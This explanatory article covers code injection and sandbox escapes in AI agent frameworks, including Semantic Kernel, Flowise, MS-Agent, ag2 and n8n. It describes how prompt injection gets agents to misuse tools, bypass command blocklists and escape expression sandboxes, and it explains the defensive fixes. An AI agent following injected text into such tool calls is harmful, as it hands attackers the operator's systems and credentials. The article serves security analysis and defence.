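# Code injection and unintended workflow execution in AI agent frameworks

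## How an agent framework turns text into actions

A language model alone only produces text. An agent framework is software that passes this text to tools, stores state and determines which step runs next. The framework supplies the functions that query a database, send an email or run a script, and it usually stores the passwords and keys those functions need. Some frameworks are programming libraries, such as LangChain, while others are servers with a visual editor in which a user draws steps as boxes and joins them with arrows. With either type, the user creates a workflow definition, which is the graph, file or visual flow that specifies the steps, their order and their conditions.

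Defects in an agent framework, or in the workflows people build with it, can cause two kinds of security failure. In code injection, an attacker's data runs as program code. In unintended workflow execution, the framework runs a workflow, or one step of it, for a person or in a situation the owner meant to exclude. Web applications and build servers had both problems long before they were connected to language models. Agent frameworks add a model whose output depends on whatever text reaches it.

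Most frameworks run some version of the same loop. In an early pattern called ReAct, the model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation of the result. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a systematic review of research on agent security, describes ReAct as an engineering blueprint for later systems. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating state. The loop repeats until the agent has met its goal, used up its budget or refused.

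### One request, from email to payment

Suppose an online shop uses a framework to answer customers' emails. The shop's workflow definition has the model read the message, look up the order and propose a refund. A staff member must approve any refund above $100, while smaller ones go straight to the payment step. A customer emails about a broken kettle.

The framework first builds a prompt. It joins the shop's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, any earlier messages and the customer's email into one text, often by filling in a template. The email can already do damage here in two ways. The model may follow a sentence in it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The email can also run as code before the model receives it. This can happen because some template languages allow expressions, which are small pieces of code evaluated to fill in a value, and the framework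 may insert the email before it evaluates the whole template.

The model then emits a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For the kettle, it might name the function `find_order` and give the customer's name as the argument. The tool call is still text, typically in JSON, a plain format for names and values, and nothing has happened outside the model yet. But the email has already influenced which function the model chose.

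Next the framework parses that text, finds the named function and, if the developer has set this up, checks the arguments against a schema that specifies their types. A proper parser only turns text into values. If the framework instead passes the text to the programming language's own evaluator, it gets the same values from a well-formed call but also runs any code in a malformed one. The schema check is useful, but although it can confirm that an argument is a string of under 80 characters, it can't confirm that the string is harmless where the function will put it.

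Then the function runs, which exposes the shop's own systems. If `find_order` only compares strings, a peculiar name harmlessly matches no order, but if it pastes the name into a database query, a shell command or a line of Python, the name can run as code. Some tools are designed to run code that the model has written. Their safety depends on who could influence that code and on whether it is contained by a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop code from reaching the host machine.

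The framework adds the result to the prompt for the model's next turn. Text from a database record or web page therefore enters the prompt as the email did, and whoever wrote it has the same chance to influence the model as the customer had. The framework may also save the result in a checkpoint, a stored copy of the workflow's state from which it can resume, for instance after a refund has waited overnight for approval. To resume, the framework deserialises the checkpoint, which means it rebuilds program objects from the stored data. Some storage formats let that data name code to run during the rebuilding, so anyone who can alter a checkpoint in such a format can run code when the framework loads it.

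Finally, the framework checks the workflow definition to find the next step. A condition compares the proposed refund with the $100 approval limit, but the model produced that figure after reading the email. If the email can make the recorded figure fall under the limit while a larger sum goes out, or make the model call the payment function directly, the shop pays without anyone's approval. The workflow definition is also data, which the framework reads from a file or database. Its conditions are often expressions, so anyone who can edit the definition controls the order of the steps and perhaps some of the code that runs.

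Dehghantanha draws two trust boundaries, one between outside content and the model's context, and the other between the model's output and anything that executes it. Emails, web pages and uploaded documents count as hostile. In classical security terms, the model is an "untrusted code generator", and operators must assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The survey also lists the components whose compromise would undermine everything else: the model's weights and system prompt, the machinery that runs tools, the store of secrets, and the index of private documents. Workflow definitions and checkpoints have no separate entry. Judging by the refund example, they should have one, because tampering with either can change what runs without touching any of the listed components.

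### Source, sink and the SQL precedent

Security analysts describe a path like the one through `find_order` by its two ends. The source is the place where untrusted data enters a program, here the email. The sink is the operation where the data does harm, here the database query. The textbook example of such a path is SQL injection, named after the language in which programs query databases. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes security guidance, illustrates it with a program that looks up a bank balance by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a web form:

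```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = " + customerName
```

The database receives a single string and parses all of it as SQL. It has no record of which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor. A visitor who types a name gets one balance. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL that makes the condition true for every row gets everybody's. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program defines the statement first and leaves a placeholder where the value will go:

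```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program supplies the name separately, so the name can fill its slot but cannot change the statement's structure. If the visitor sends the same fragment of SQL, the database looks for a user with that exact string as a name and finds none. This works even if nobody recognises the attack, which is an advantage over escaping, where special characters in the input are marked so that the database treats them as ordinary text. OWASP strongly discourages escaping because it considers the method fragile and because the details differ between databases.

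Parameterised queries have limits that matter for agents. A placeholder can hold a value, but it can't hold a table name, a column name or a sort direction. For those, OWASP recommends an allowlist, which permits listed items and rejects all others. A visitor can also type another customer's name instead of SQL. The name is an ordinary value, and the program has the authority to read that customer's balance, so the query returns it. The program is then a confused deputy, a privileged program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it. OWASP advises reducing the database account's privileges, which limits the damage but doesn't help the program tell one caller from another.

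Nearly all of this carries over to the code inside an agent framework's tools. If `find_order` uses a parameterised query, the database handles the strange name the same way whether it came from a web form or from a model under an attacker's influence. The prompt has no equivalent protection. Instructions and email reach the model in one sequence, and although frameworks label the parts, no placeholder fixes the meaning of the instructions before the email arrives. Dehghantanha reports that cleaning the input, separating roles and marking off quoted content all help but are not yet reliable. A tool built to run model-written code has no equivalent fix either, because there is no fixed statement to insert a value into.

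The confused deputy problem is also broader in an agent than in the bank example, where the visitor only chooses a value for a query the programmer has already written. In an agent, injected text can influence which function runs as well as its arguments. A call to the payment function with a valid account number and amount will pass every parser and schema, even if injected text caused it.

### Three attackers

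The seriousness of a flaw depends heavily on what the attacker must have beforehand. Three starting positions cover most cases.

The weakest attacker can only supply text that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a file in a public code repository. Dehghantanha distinguishes between an external attacker, who talks to the agent as any user might, and a malicious content provider, who may never use the agent but publishes a page for someone else's agent to fetch. Both usually have to get the model to take the action they want, and text that works on one model may fail on another. The exceptions are flaws like the template problem above, where the framework evaluates the text directly.

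An attacker who can reach the framework's server can send network requests to the same addresses that the visual editor uses, without manipulating the model. The attacker may be able to start a workflow, submit stored state or upload a definition. Such an attack resembles an ordinary web application attack and tends to work the same way each time. The risk depends heavily on whether the server requires a login first.

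Someone the owner allows to write workflows can also be an attacker, depending on the installation. On a laptop with one user, a workflow that runs arbitrary code gives its author no new power. On a server that several teams or customers share, permission to arrange steps is much narrower than permission to run any code on the host, where everyone's credentials may be stored. The same defect can therefore be harmless in one installation and critical in another. The nearest class in Dehghantanha's survey is the insider or developer, who has direct access to configuration and secrets, though the survey mostly discusses unintended mistakes by this group.

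Its remaining two classes lead to these positions. An attacker who takes over an outside service that the agent relies on, such as an email account, can supply text that looks trustworthy. An attacker who plants malicious code in a plugin or package starts inside the framework, with the agent's privileges.

### Three outcomes

The most familiar outcome of an attack is remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Unless a sandbox restricts it, that code can read the files and use the keys and network connections available to the framework's process.

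In a second kind of outcome, an unintended workflow runs. All the code is the shop's own, but the workflow starts for a caller who had no right to start it, or works on another customer's data.

The third is a missed gate. A gate is a step, such as validation or human approval, that must come before a sensitive action. Here the right workflow runs for the right person, but the workflow sends the money before anyone has approved it.

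These outcomes need different fixes. A sandbox around the Python interpreter won't stop a $900 refund that skipped approval, because the payment function is authorized to make payments. A log of the functions that ran may not help much either unless it also records approvals, since an unapproved payment can look like any other. One outcome can also lead to another. An attacker who gains code execution on the server may be able to rewrite the workflow definition and remove the approval step.

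Severity ratings tend to be higher for code injection than for unintended workflow execution. Hossain and colleagues rate code injection and sandbox escape as critical, and they give a rating of high to tool manipulation, in which an attacker gets an agent to call tools it should not. Yet their definition of critical includes irreversible state changes, and an unapproved payment could easily be one.

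### OWASP's category for unexpected code execution

In December 2025 OWASP published a list of the ten most serious risks for agent applications. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, according to OWASP (2025), and the review board included people from the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The fifth risk, ASI05, is "Unexpected Code Execution". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write about it in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that natural-language execution paths have opened "dangerous new avenues for remote code execution".

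*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, describes ASI05 more fully, as covering unsafe code generation, agent deserialisation and shell execution "triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs". That slide is labelled "Release Candidate", so the final entry may differ in its details. A later slide defines ASI05 more simply as what happens "when agents generate or run unsafe code as part of a task", and gives the example of Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent that ran commands it had found on a web page.

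The definition fits the text-only attacker well, but it fits a person who sends a request directly to the server less well, unless "poisoned inputs" includes any hostile request. It also covers only the first of the three outcomes. The same slides place workflow hijacking under goal hijacking (ASI01) and tool misuse (ASI02), and borrowed authority under identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). A skipped gate has no entry of its own. The closest is ASI09, on human trust in agents, but it deals with approvals that a person actually gives after reading misleading output. Someone who used only ASI05 as a checklist for an agent framework would miss much of the problem.

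### How much research there is

Few academic papers study these flaws. Hossain and colleagues searched six scholarly databases, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers, all from January 2023 to December 2025. They divide an agent into four layers: perception, which takes in text; the "brain", which plans; action, which calls tools and runs code; and interaction, which connects the agent with other agents and with shared memory. Perception, where they place prompt injection, appears in 56 papers (66%), while the action layer appears in four (4.7%). They count three papers on code injection and two on sandbox escape, and they found no dedicated method for detecting a sandbox escape.

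The 4.7% figure is uncertain, because the review's own table of vulnerability types cites nine different papers in the action layer, which would make it about 11%. Assigning each paper to a single layer can't explain the gap, since the four layers' counts add up to 119 for 85 papers. A second reader agreed with the first on 94% of vulnerability classifications, but checked only 15 papers. If four of the 85 papers belong to the action layer, a sample that size would include fewer than one of them on average. Even with nine papers, though, the imbalance is large and its direction is clear.

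Hossain and colleagues attribute this largely to convenience. A researcher can test prompt injection with only access to a model, whereas studying code injection requires a complete agent with realistic tools. They also rated action-layer papers less reproducible, at an average of 3.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9 for perception papers. They call the distribution of research misaligned with real-world risk, which may well be right, but a count of papers isn't enough to establish it. Their severity levels are based on the worst cases described in the literature, not on a count of actual incidents.

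The review also includes nothing published in 2026. It searched scholarly databases, so it may miss defects in particular frameworks, which often become known through maintainers' security advisories and CVE records, the public identifiers of known vulnerabilities.

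## Model-written arguments that reach an interpreter

In the kettle example, `find_order` would be dangerous if it pasted a customer's name into a query. Researchers have found the same mistake in many agent frameworks. These frameworks build Python, SQL or a shell command from text the model wrote, then pass it to an interpreter, the program that runs such code.

Tools differ in how much of the code they take from the model. Some need only a single value, such as a city name, and the developer writes the rest. Others have the model write a whole program, because they are meant to answer whatever a user asks about a spreadsheet. A developer can fix a single-value tool almost completely, but a tool that runs whole programs is much harder to make safe.

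### LLMSmith

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023; final version presented at the security conference CCS in 2024) was the first systematic study of this flaw. The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that run code, such as Python's `exec` and `eval`, and traces calls backwards until it reaches a function that application developers use. The researchers then checked each path by hand. They examined 11 frameworks and reported 20 vulnerabilities, 19 that allowed remote code execution and one that let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 CVE numbers were assigned.

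The paper's abstract reports the 20 vulnerabilities as being "in 11 LLM-integrated frameworks", but its results table lists none for Auto-GPT, which ran code inside a Docker container, so all 20 belong to the other ten. Three of LangChain's five vulnerabilities are in separate functions but share a cause and a CVE number, and someone else had already discovered a fourth. An earlier version of the study reported only 13 flaws in six frameworks, and those figures still appear in other work, such as *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023).

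Seventeen of the 20 start from a prompt. LangChain's agent for CSV files is typical. A user asks a question about a table, the framework wraps the question in a template, the model replies with Python, and the framework runs the code without checking it. The other three start from a file the framework loads or a request sent directly to the server.

Liu and colleagues also attacked 51 public web applications and succeeded against 17. Sixteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. In 14 cases they could take full control of the server. Of the other 34 applications, 13 were malfunctioning and ten couldn't run code. Excluding those 23, the attacks worked on 17 of 28.

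The sample was not random, though. The researchers picked 24 of the applications because their public source code called a function already known to be vulnerable, and attacks succeeded against 14 of them. They chose 27 others from descriptions in app directories, and attacks succeeded against only three. The study therefore shows that the flaw had reached working applications, but not how common it was among applications in general.

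Seven of the 16 applications with remote code execution ran a system command when the researchers simply asked. Another seven needed wording that overcame the model's refusals or the framework's instructions, and two needed code that got around restrictions on Python. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables, had an accidental defence in its template, which was so much longer than the attack that the model often failed to follow the malicious request. These tests date from the time of GPT-3.5, so the proportions are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

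Researchers have since collected many more cases. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) compiled 116 to test whether language models can repair them. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analysed 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects and classed 81.5% as traditional problems, such as injection and faulty access control. It attributed the other 18.5% to features specific to language models, including the use of generated output in other systems. Model-written arguments do not fit neatly into either category, because they are a new source of input to a type of sink that has existed for decades.

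Some frameworks were still executing model-written arguments without checks in 2026. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-37003* (2026), an entry published in August by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the framework Agno passes these arguments directly to `exec` and to a function that starts operating-system commands, in all versions up to 2.5.8. OSV's *GHSA-2763-cj5r-c79m* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives a similar flaw in the framework PraisonAI a severity score of 9.6.

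More of the known flaws now involve a check that failed. LLMSmith had already found a few of these. The researchers escaped PandasAI's home-made sandbox, and they could bypass LlamaIndex's fix for one flaw through a third-party library. The sink has also been found in functions that don't appear to run code, such as a hotel search.

### A hotel search that evaluates Python

Microsoft's security researchers found two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source agent framework. One of them, CVE-2026-26030, let an attacker use a prompt to run code on the agent's machine. The attacker needed a way to get text to the model. The agent also had to use the framework's search plugin, in its default configuration, with the in-memory vector store, which lets a program search records by similarity of meaning.

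The researchers built a demonstration agent that finds hotels. It offers the model one function, `search_hotels`, which takes a city. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model emits a tool call with the city set to Paris, and the plugin narrows the list to that city before it ranks the remaining hotels by similarity. To do the narrowing, the framework pasted the city into a template, a technique called string interpolation, and obtained this line of Python:

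```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

The line is a string describing a function that takes a record `x` and returns true if the record's city is Paris. The framework passed this string to Python's `eval`, which parses it as code and returns a working function.

The template allows a city's name to contain a quotation mark. The Italian city of L'Aquila would break the line, because Python would read the apostrophe as the end of the name and could not parse the rest. An attacker who controls the argument can follow the quotation mark with valid Python, and the framework will run it. This is the same mistake as in the bank-balance query, except that the code is Python instead of SQL and the value comes from a model instead of a web form.

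Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the danger and put a validator in front of `eval`. The validator parsed the string into a syntax tree, a structured description of the code's parts. It required the whole string to be a lambda expression, a small unnamed function, which ruled out import statements and class definitions. It also searched the tree for names on a blocklist, such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`. If the string passed, the framework evaluated it in an environment without Python's built-in functions, so that any code that slipped through would have nothing dangerous to call.

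These checks were insufficient. The lambda requirement applied only to the outermost expression, so a valid lambda could still contain an attack. The blocklist omitted several names that Python code can use to load a module or start a program, and the validator didn't inspect every kind of expression that can contain a forbidden name.

Removing the built-in functions failed because every Python value carries a reference to its class, and classes refer to related classes. Code can follow these references from an ordinary value to the machinery that loads modules, without using a built-in function by name. With a single prompt, the researchers made the agent's computer open the Windows calculator, which customarily stands in for any program an attacker might choose. They did not report how often such a prompt succeeds or how the rate varies between models.

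A longer blocklist would have stopped that particular attack, but an attacker needs only one route through the language that the blocklist's author missed. Microsoft calls blocklists in languages like Python "inherently fragile" for this reason.

The patch, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, has four layers, and three of them are allowlists. The first permits only certain kinds of expression in a filter, such as comparisons, arithmetic and literal values. The second permits calls only to functions known to be safe. The third permits only one bare name, the filter's own parameter (`x` in the example), so a filter can no longer mention `eval` or the module that gives access to the operating system. The fourth is still a blocklist, covering the attributes that lead from a value to its class and from there to other objects.

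These layers stop a filter from starting a program, but as Microsoft describes them, they don't separate the city value from the code around it. The allowlist permits "and" and "or" because real filters need them, so a value that broke out of its quotation marks could in principle still add a condition that is true of every record. This would hardly matter in a hotel search, but if the filter kept customers from seeing each other's documents, the added condition would expose those documents without setting off a code-execution alarm. Microsoft doesn't mention whether the new version also changed how the framework inserts the value.

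Operators who upgrade still don't know whether someone exploited the flaw earlier. Microsoft advises them to work out how long a vulnerable version was installed and to look for unexpected programs that the agent's process started during that time.

### A file function outside the sandbox

The other Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved a plugin for running model-written Python safely and did not depend on the framework mistaking a string for code. The plugin sends the Python to a container in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The container has its own file system, so even hostile code cannot touch the host, the machine where the agent runs. The plugin also has helper functions that run on the host and upload files to the container or download files from it.

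In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, a developer makes a function available to the model by placing the attribute `[KernelFunction]` above its definition. The download helper, `DownloadFileAsync`, had that attribute by accident, so the framework listed it, along with its parameters, among the model's tools. One parameter determines where on the host the function saves the file, and the function accepted any location.

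An attacker who could inject a prompt could thus have the agent write a script inside the container and save it on the host, in the folder from which Windows starts programs when a user signs in, without breaking the container's isolation. The upload helper, in both the Python and .NET versions, accepted any path on the host, so the attacker could also have the agent copy passwords or SSH keys, which give access to other machines, into the sandbox.

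Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package removes the attribute, so only the developer's own code can call the download function. The patch also adds a check that resolves the path to its full form and compares it with a list of permitted directories. Uploads received similar protection, but a developer has to turn it on.

A parameterised call would not have helped here, because the path reached the function as an ordinary value of the right type and the function used it as its author intended. The agent was a confused deputy, since it had permission to write files on the host. Auto-GPT had a comparable weakness in 2023. Liu and colleagues recount that an attacker could escape its Docker container by overwriting the file that configures the container. In both products, a file write defeated an otherwise sound sandbox, so anyone assessing a sandbox also needs a list of the host functions that the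 model can call.

### Flowise's CSV agent

Flowise is a server with a visual editor, and its CSV Agent box answers questions about a table. The project's advisory, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), describes how it works. Flowise reads the column names and types from the file and puts them into a prompt with the user's question. The prompt includes instructions to write Python that answers the question, using only the data-analysis libraries pandas and numpy, and a warning that Flowise will reject anything else. Flowise checks the model's reply against a list of forbidden text patterns and, if none match, runs it in Pyodide, a version of Python built for web browsers.

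In the LLMSmith tests, two applications resisted attack because they used Pyodide to run the model's code in the visitor's own browser, where attackers could harm only themselves. Flowise ran Pyodide on the server. By default, Pyodide lets Python code call the JavaScript environment around it. In Flowise, that environment was the server's own process, with functions that read files and start programs, rather than a web page confined by the browser.

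The list of patterns was therefore the only real barrier, and it failed repeatedly. The advisory of 21 April 2026 described a way past it in version 3.0.13, which the developers had fixed in 3.1.0. Two days later, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative notified them of another, according to its *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The programme, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, had also found the earlier flaw. The new one, CVE-2026-70477, affected version 3.1.1. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), an attacker needs no login, only the ability to send a message to a flow that contains a CSV Agent.

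OSV's *GHSA-52fh-8v99-63c2* (2026), an advisory on a closely related bypass, explains why the earlier patches did not last. They relied entirely on the pattern list. Flowise is written in JavaScript, whose pattern matching treats some Unicode characters differently from Python's parser, so a name could pass the check and still reach Python as a forbidden one. The advisory concludes that the earlier flaws were, in effect, back in version 3.1.2.

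The official record of CVE-2026-70477, MITRE's *Flowise* (2026), gives a severity of 9.5 and lists version 3.1.3 as the fix, but its machine-readable field marks only versions below 3.1.2 as affected. A scanner using this field would not flag a server running 3.1.2, but one using GitLab's entry would.

The same release repaired another flaw in the CSV Agent that didn't involve the model's output. Before any question reaches the model, Flowise runs a fixed piece of Python to load the table, and it used to paste the encoded file between quotation marks in that code. Neither of Flowise's two validators inspected the result, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-69264* (2026). Someone with permission to create or edit flows could plant a file with code hidden in it, and any visitor's request would then run that code.

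A second report of this flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2026-69255* (2026), ranks three remedies from best to worst: passing the file's content to Python as a variable, checking that the content has the right format, and escaping special characters. Flowise chose the first, according to *CVE-2026-69264*, an analysis of the patch by the security firm SecureLayer7. The Python code now refers to the content by name, so the content no longer sits inside quotation marks that it could break out of.

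That remedy can't help with CVE-2026-70477, where the model writes the program itself. The official record doesn't describe how 3.1.3 handles this case differently. If the release only improved the pattern list, an operator should expect another bypass.

### Filters for shell commands

Filtering is even less reliable for a shell, the program that interprets operating-system commands. Before running a command, the shell splits the text at separators, fills in variables and may replace part of the text with another command's output, so the command that runs can differ from the text the filter checked.

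The shell tool in MS-Agent, a framework from the ModelScope project, has this weakness (CVE-2026-2256). The `check_safe()` function compares each command with a blocklist of text patterns, but an attacker can word a command so that it passes. The attacker doesn't need access to the server. According to CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), the agent may only need to summarise a document or analyse code that contains the malicious text. The commands then run with the privileges of the agent's process.

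SecurityWeek, citing the researcher who found the flaw, reports that MS-Agent put commands through six layers of validation. Some attacks got past all six by using interpreters that the tool trusted, and others by exploiting differences between how the filter and the shell split a command. Layers that all examine the same text tend to miss the same attacks.

The coordination centre, which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports, notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026. When it published its note on 2 March, it had received neither a patch nor a statement. It recommended using MS-Agent only with trusted or validated content, running it in a sandbox or with minimal permissions, and replacing the blocklist with a strict allowlist.

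The open-source framework ag2 had a narrower version of the problem in its `ShellAdapter` component. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), which reproduces the CVE record of 5 November, the filter did not block certain characters that a shell uses to separate commands, so a caller could append a second command to a permitted one. The flaw affects versions from 0.13.2 up to the fix in 1.1.1. OffSeq also lists the project's `autogen` package as affected up to version 0.14.1 and gives no fixed version for it.

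The severity score for ag2, 8.8, is based on an attacker who already has a basic account, which is more access than MS-Agent's attacker needs. OffSeq had no evidence of exploitation on the day of publication, but that was too early for the lack of evidence to mean much.

Flaws like those in these two frameworks are common. The security firm Adversa AI tested 11 popular open-source coding and computer-use agents and found that attackers could get past the command filters of ten, as reported in SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

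An allowlist can fail in the same way if a shell interprets the command after the check. Network-AI, software that coordinates several agents, had an allowlist that its documentation called the main control against a compromised agent. The software compared the whole command with patterns such as `git *`, meaning the version-control program git followed by any text, and then passed the command to a shell. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54051* describes how that text could include a separator and a second, unrelated command, so a caller with permission to use git could run any command.

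Version 5.9.1 of Network-AI no longer runs commands through a shell. It splits each command into a program and a list of arguments and starts the program directly, so a separator inside an argument is treated as an ordinary character. It also rejects commands with unquoted separators. PraisonAI's advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-461* (2026), likewise recommends passing commands as argument lists instead of raw strings.

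### Repairing the sink

A prompt has no equivalent of a parameterised query, but most of the sinks in these cases do. For a shell command, it is the argument list. For Flowise's table-loading code, it is the variable. For the hotel search, the developer could write the comparison into the program and refer to the city by name:

```
lambda x: x.city == city
```

Python parses this line once, when it loads the program, and no request can change it afterwards. The framework needs neither `eval` nor a validator. A search for L'Aquila returns hotels there, and malicious Python passed as the city name matches no hotels. An attacker can still manipulate the model, but only to change which city it searches for.

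An argument list protects less than a parameterised query does, because the program that receives the arguments may interpret them as code. Node.js can run JavaScript passed to it as an argument, so an allowlist entry that permits Node.js with any arguments permits arbitrary code, with or without a shell. A developer has to decide which arguments each program may receive, and some programs cannot safely be on the allowlist at all.

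These remedies don't help when the model writes the entire program, as it does for the CSV agents of LangChain and Flowise. A parameterised query would not have stopped even the one SQL injection that Liu and colleagues achieved, because the model wrote the whole command that the database ran.

Developers can make such tools narrower. A table agent could offer the model a fixed set of operations, such as filtering a column or computing an average, and accept only column names and values as arguments. The agent then couldn't answer questions that need other operations. Developers can instead keep the general tool and isolate the code it runs. However, Liu and colleagues found that Auto-GPT's separate container for each piece of code made it considerably less efficient, and that running Pyodide in the browser meant slow loading and few available libraries. They suggest that they found so few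 protected applications partly because developers are reluctant to accept these drawbacks.

Some developers try to solve the problem earlier, in the prompt or the model. Flowise instructed the model in its prompt not to import modules or touch the operating system, but attackers still got through. Liu and colleagues point out that many different prompts can produce the same code, so a prompt filter has far more to recognise than a control on the code itself. An attacker may also be able to bypass the model. In Flowise, a user with permission to edit a flow could connect it to their own server, which posed as the model and returned malicious Python. The real model's resistance to manipulation would not have helped, because it would never have received the request.

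A model's resistance to injected instructions has some value when the harmful argument is a valid one. If a model reliably ignored instructions in the documents it read, injected text could not have made it misuse `DownloadFileAsync`, and the shop's refund would be safer too. But no current method makes a model that reliable. Microsoft advises assuming that an attacker controls every tool parameter the model can influence. Following that advice takes one line of code for a tool that needs only a city.

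## Expressions inside workflow definitions

Unlike a hotel search, a workflow platform needs to run code from outside, because its users type expressions into fields in the workflow definition. The server evaluates these expressions every time the workflow runs. The shop in the refund example needs conditions such as "the amount is over $100" and values such as "the customer's email address in lower case", and no fixed menu of options could cover everything a business might want.

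Researchers have studied this most closely in n8n, an open-source workflow server with a visual editor. More than 230,000 organisations use it, according to Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, and many of them connect language models to their other systems with it. Any field in an n8n workflow can hold an expression instead of fixed text. Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, gives this one as an example:

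```
={{ $json.email.toLowerCase() }}
```

The part between the braces is ordinary JavaScript, and `$json` holds the data from the previous step. The server evaluates this code in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser and normally lets it read files and start other programs. n8n has to accept JavaScript from workflow authors without letting it do either.

The attacker in most of these cases is a workflow author on a shared server, or someone who has stolen an author's account. An attacker who escapes the sandbox can run commands with the privileges of the n8n process, which also holds the key that decrypts every credential stored in n8n. Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security used such an escape to redirect a company's calls to an AI provider through their own server, while the workflows kept producing normal results.

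### How n8n evaluated an expression

Until 2026, n8n prepared every expression in four steps. Suppose the shop's condition is `$json.total > 100`. A parser first turned this text into a syntax tree, with a node for the comparison at the top and nodes for `$json.total` and the number 100 below it.

A rewriter then looks for bare names, meaning names that stand alone, like `$json`, and not after a dot, like `total`. It replaces each one with a lookup in an object that contains only the data an expression may use. In simplified form:

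```
$json.total > 100            (as the author typed it)
data["$json"].total > 100    (after rewriting)
```

Rewriting doesn't change the result for `$json`, but it matters for a name like `process`, which in Node.js refers to an object that controls the running server. After rewriting, the expression looks up `process` in the workflow's data and doesn't reach the real object.

In the third step, n8n turns the tree back into JavaScript and compiles it into a function. In the fourth, it runs the function, with further checks on certain operations. One of these checks compares property names with a blocklist, because code could otherwise follow properties from a harmless value to a dangerous function, as with Python in Semantic Kernel.

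### Escapes from December to February

On 19 December 2025, n8n's developers disclosed CVE-2025-68613, which let workflow authors run code on the server because the engine did not isolate expressions well enough, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Two days later, Pillar's researchers found another way to escape this isolation, which became CVE-2026-25049.

The property blocklist recognised a forbidden name after a dot or inside ordinary quotation marks, but not inside backticks, which JavaScript also accepts around strings. The researchers used this gap to replace a function that the JavaScript engine calls when it formats an error report. When the engine calls this function, it passes in objects from outside the sandbox. A separate check was meant to neutralise `this`, a keyword that can give access to the global object, but it did not cover arrow functions, a compact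 way of writing functions.

n8n released a patch within two days, on 23 December. The next day Pillar had a bypass. The patched check handled backticks but still inspected only direct access to a property. JavaScript also has built-in functions that set a property and take its name as an argument, and the check treated such a name as an ordinary string. Pillar's researchers sent n8n a proposed repair on Christmas Day, and version 2.4.0 followed in January with nine security fixes. When Cohen published the findings on 4 February, the post credited that version with addressing "the architectural issue, not just the symptoms". (Cohen and Fogel's later paper gives 2.5.2 as the first fully patched 2.x version, so an operator should go by that number.)

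Pillar's researchers found the next escape, CVE-2026-27577, three days after that post. It relied on JavaScript's spread syntax, in which three dots copy the contents of one object into another. For example, `{...customer}` makes a new object with all of the customer's fields. n8n's rewriter decided what to do with a bare name by looking at the node directly above it in the tree. It had rules for 25 types of parent node and left the name unchanged under any other type, including the spread. A dangerous name inside a spread therefore went into the compiled function as typed, and Node.js resolved it to the real object.

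The developers had tried to guard against forgetting a node type. They wrote the rewriter in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks types before the program runs, and the final branch called a function that should trigger a TypeScript error if any case is missing. But the library that defined the node types had put the spread outside the categories TypeScript was checking, so its absence triggered no error. When the program ran, the function let unlisted node types through.

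The nine fixes in version 2.4.0 did not help because, according to Cohen and Fogel, all nine were runtime checks, and the spread got past the rewriter before the compiled function existed. Once that function is running, nothing marks the name as one the rewriter missed. The runtime check on property names covered names computed inside square brackets, but the attack used dots. The check on `this` was irrelevant because the attack didn't use `this`. The blocklist lacked the function that the attackers used to load a module.

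The paper's claim that the nine fixes never executed is too strong, though. Its own list of fixes includes wider coverage of syntax types, and Cohen's earlier post places two of the named sanitisers at the syntax-tree stage, before compilation. At least some of the new checks probably ran but tested for something else, so moving more checks to an earlier stage would not have been enough. The rewriter needed to treat unrecognised node types as errors.

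n8n released the patch on 25 February, in versions 2.10.1, 2.9.3 and 1.123.22. It added the spread to the rewriter's list and blocked four sensitive names, including `process`.

In the same months, Nehorai (2026) reported two other escapes in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*. One, rated 9.9, was in the expression engine and used `with`, an old JavaScript statement that changes where the program looks up names. The other, rated 8.5, was in the step that runs Python.

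### What 35% coverage means

Cohen and Fogel counted 72 node types in ESTree, the community standard for JavaScript syntax trees. The rewriter handled 25 of them, or about 35%. The spread was one of the 47 types it did not handle.

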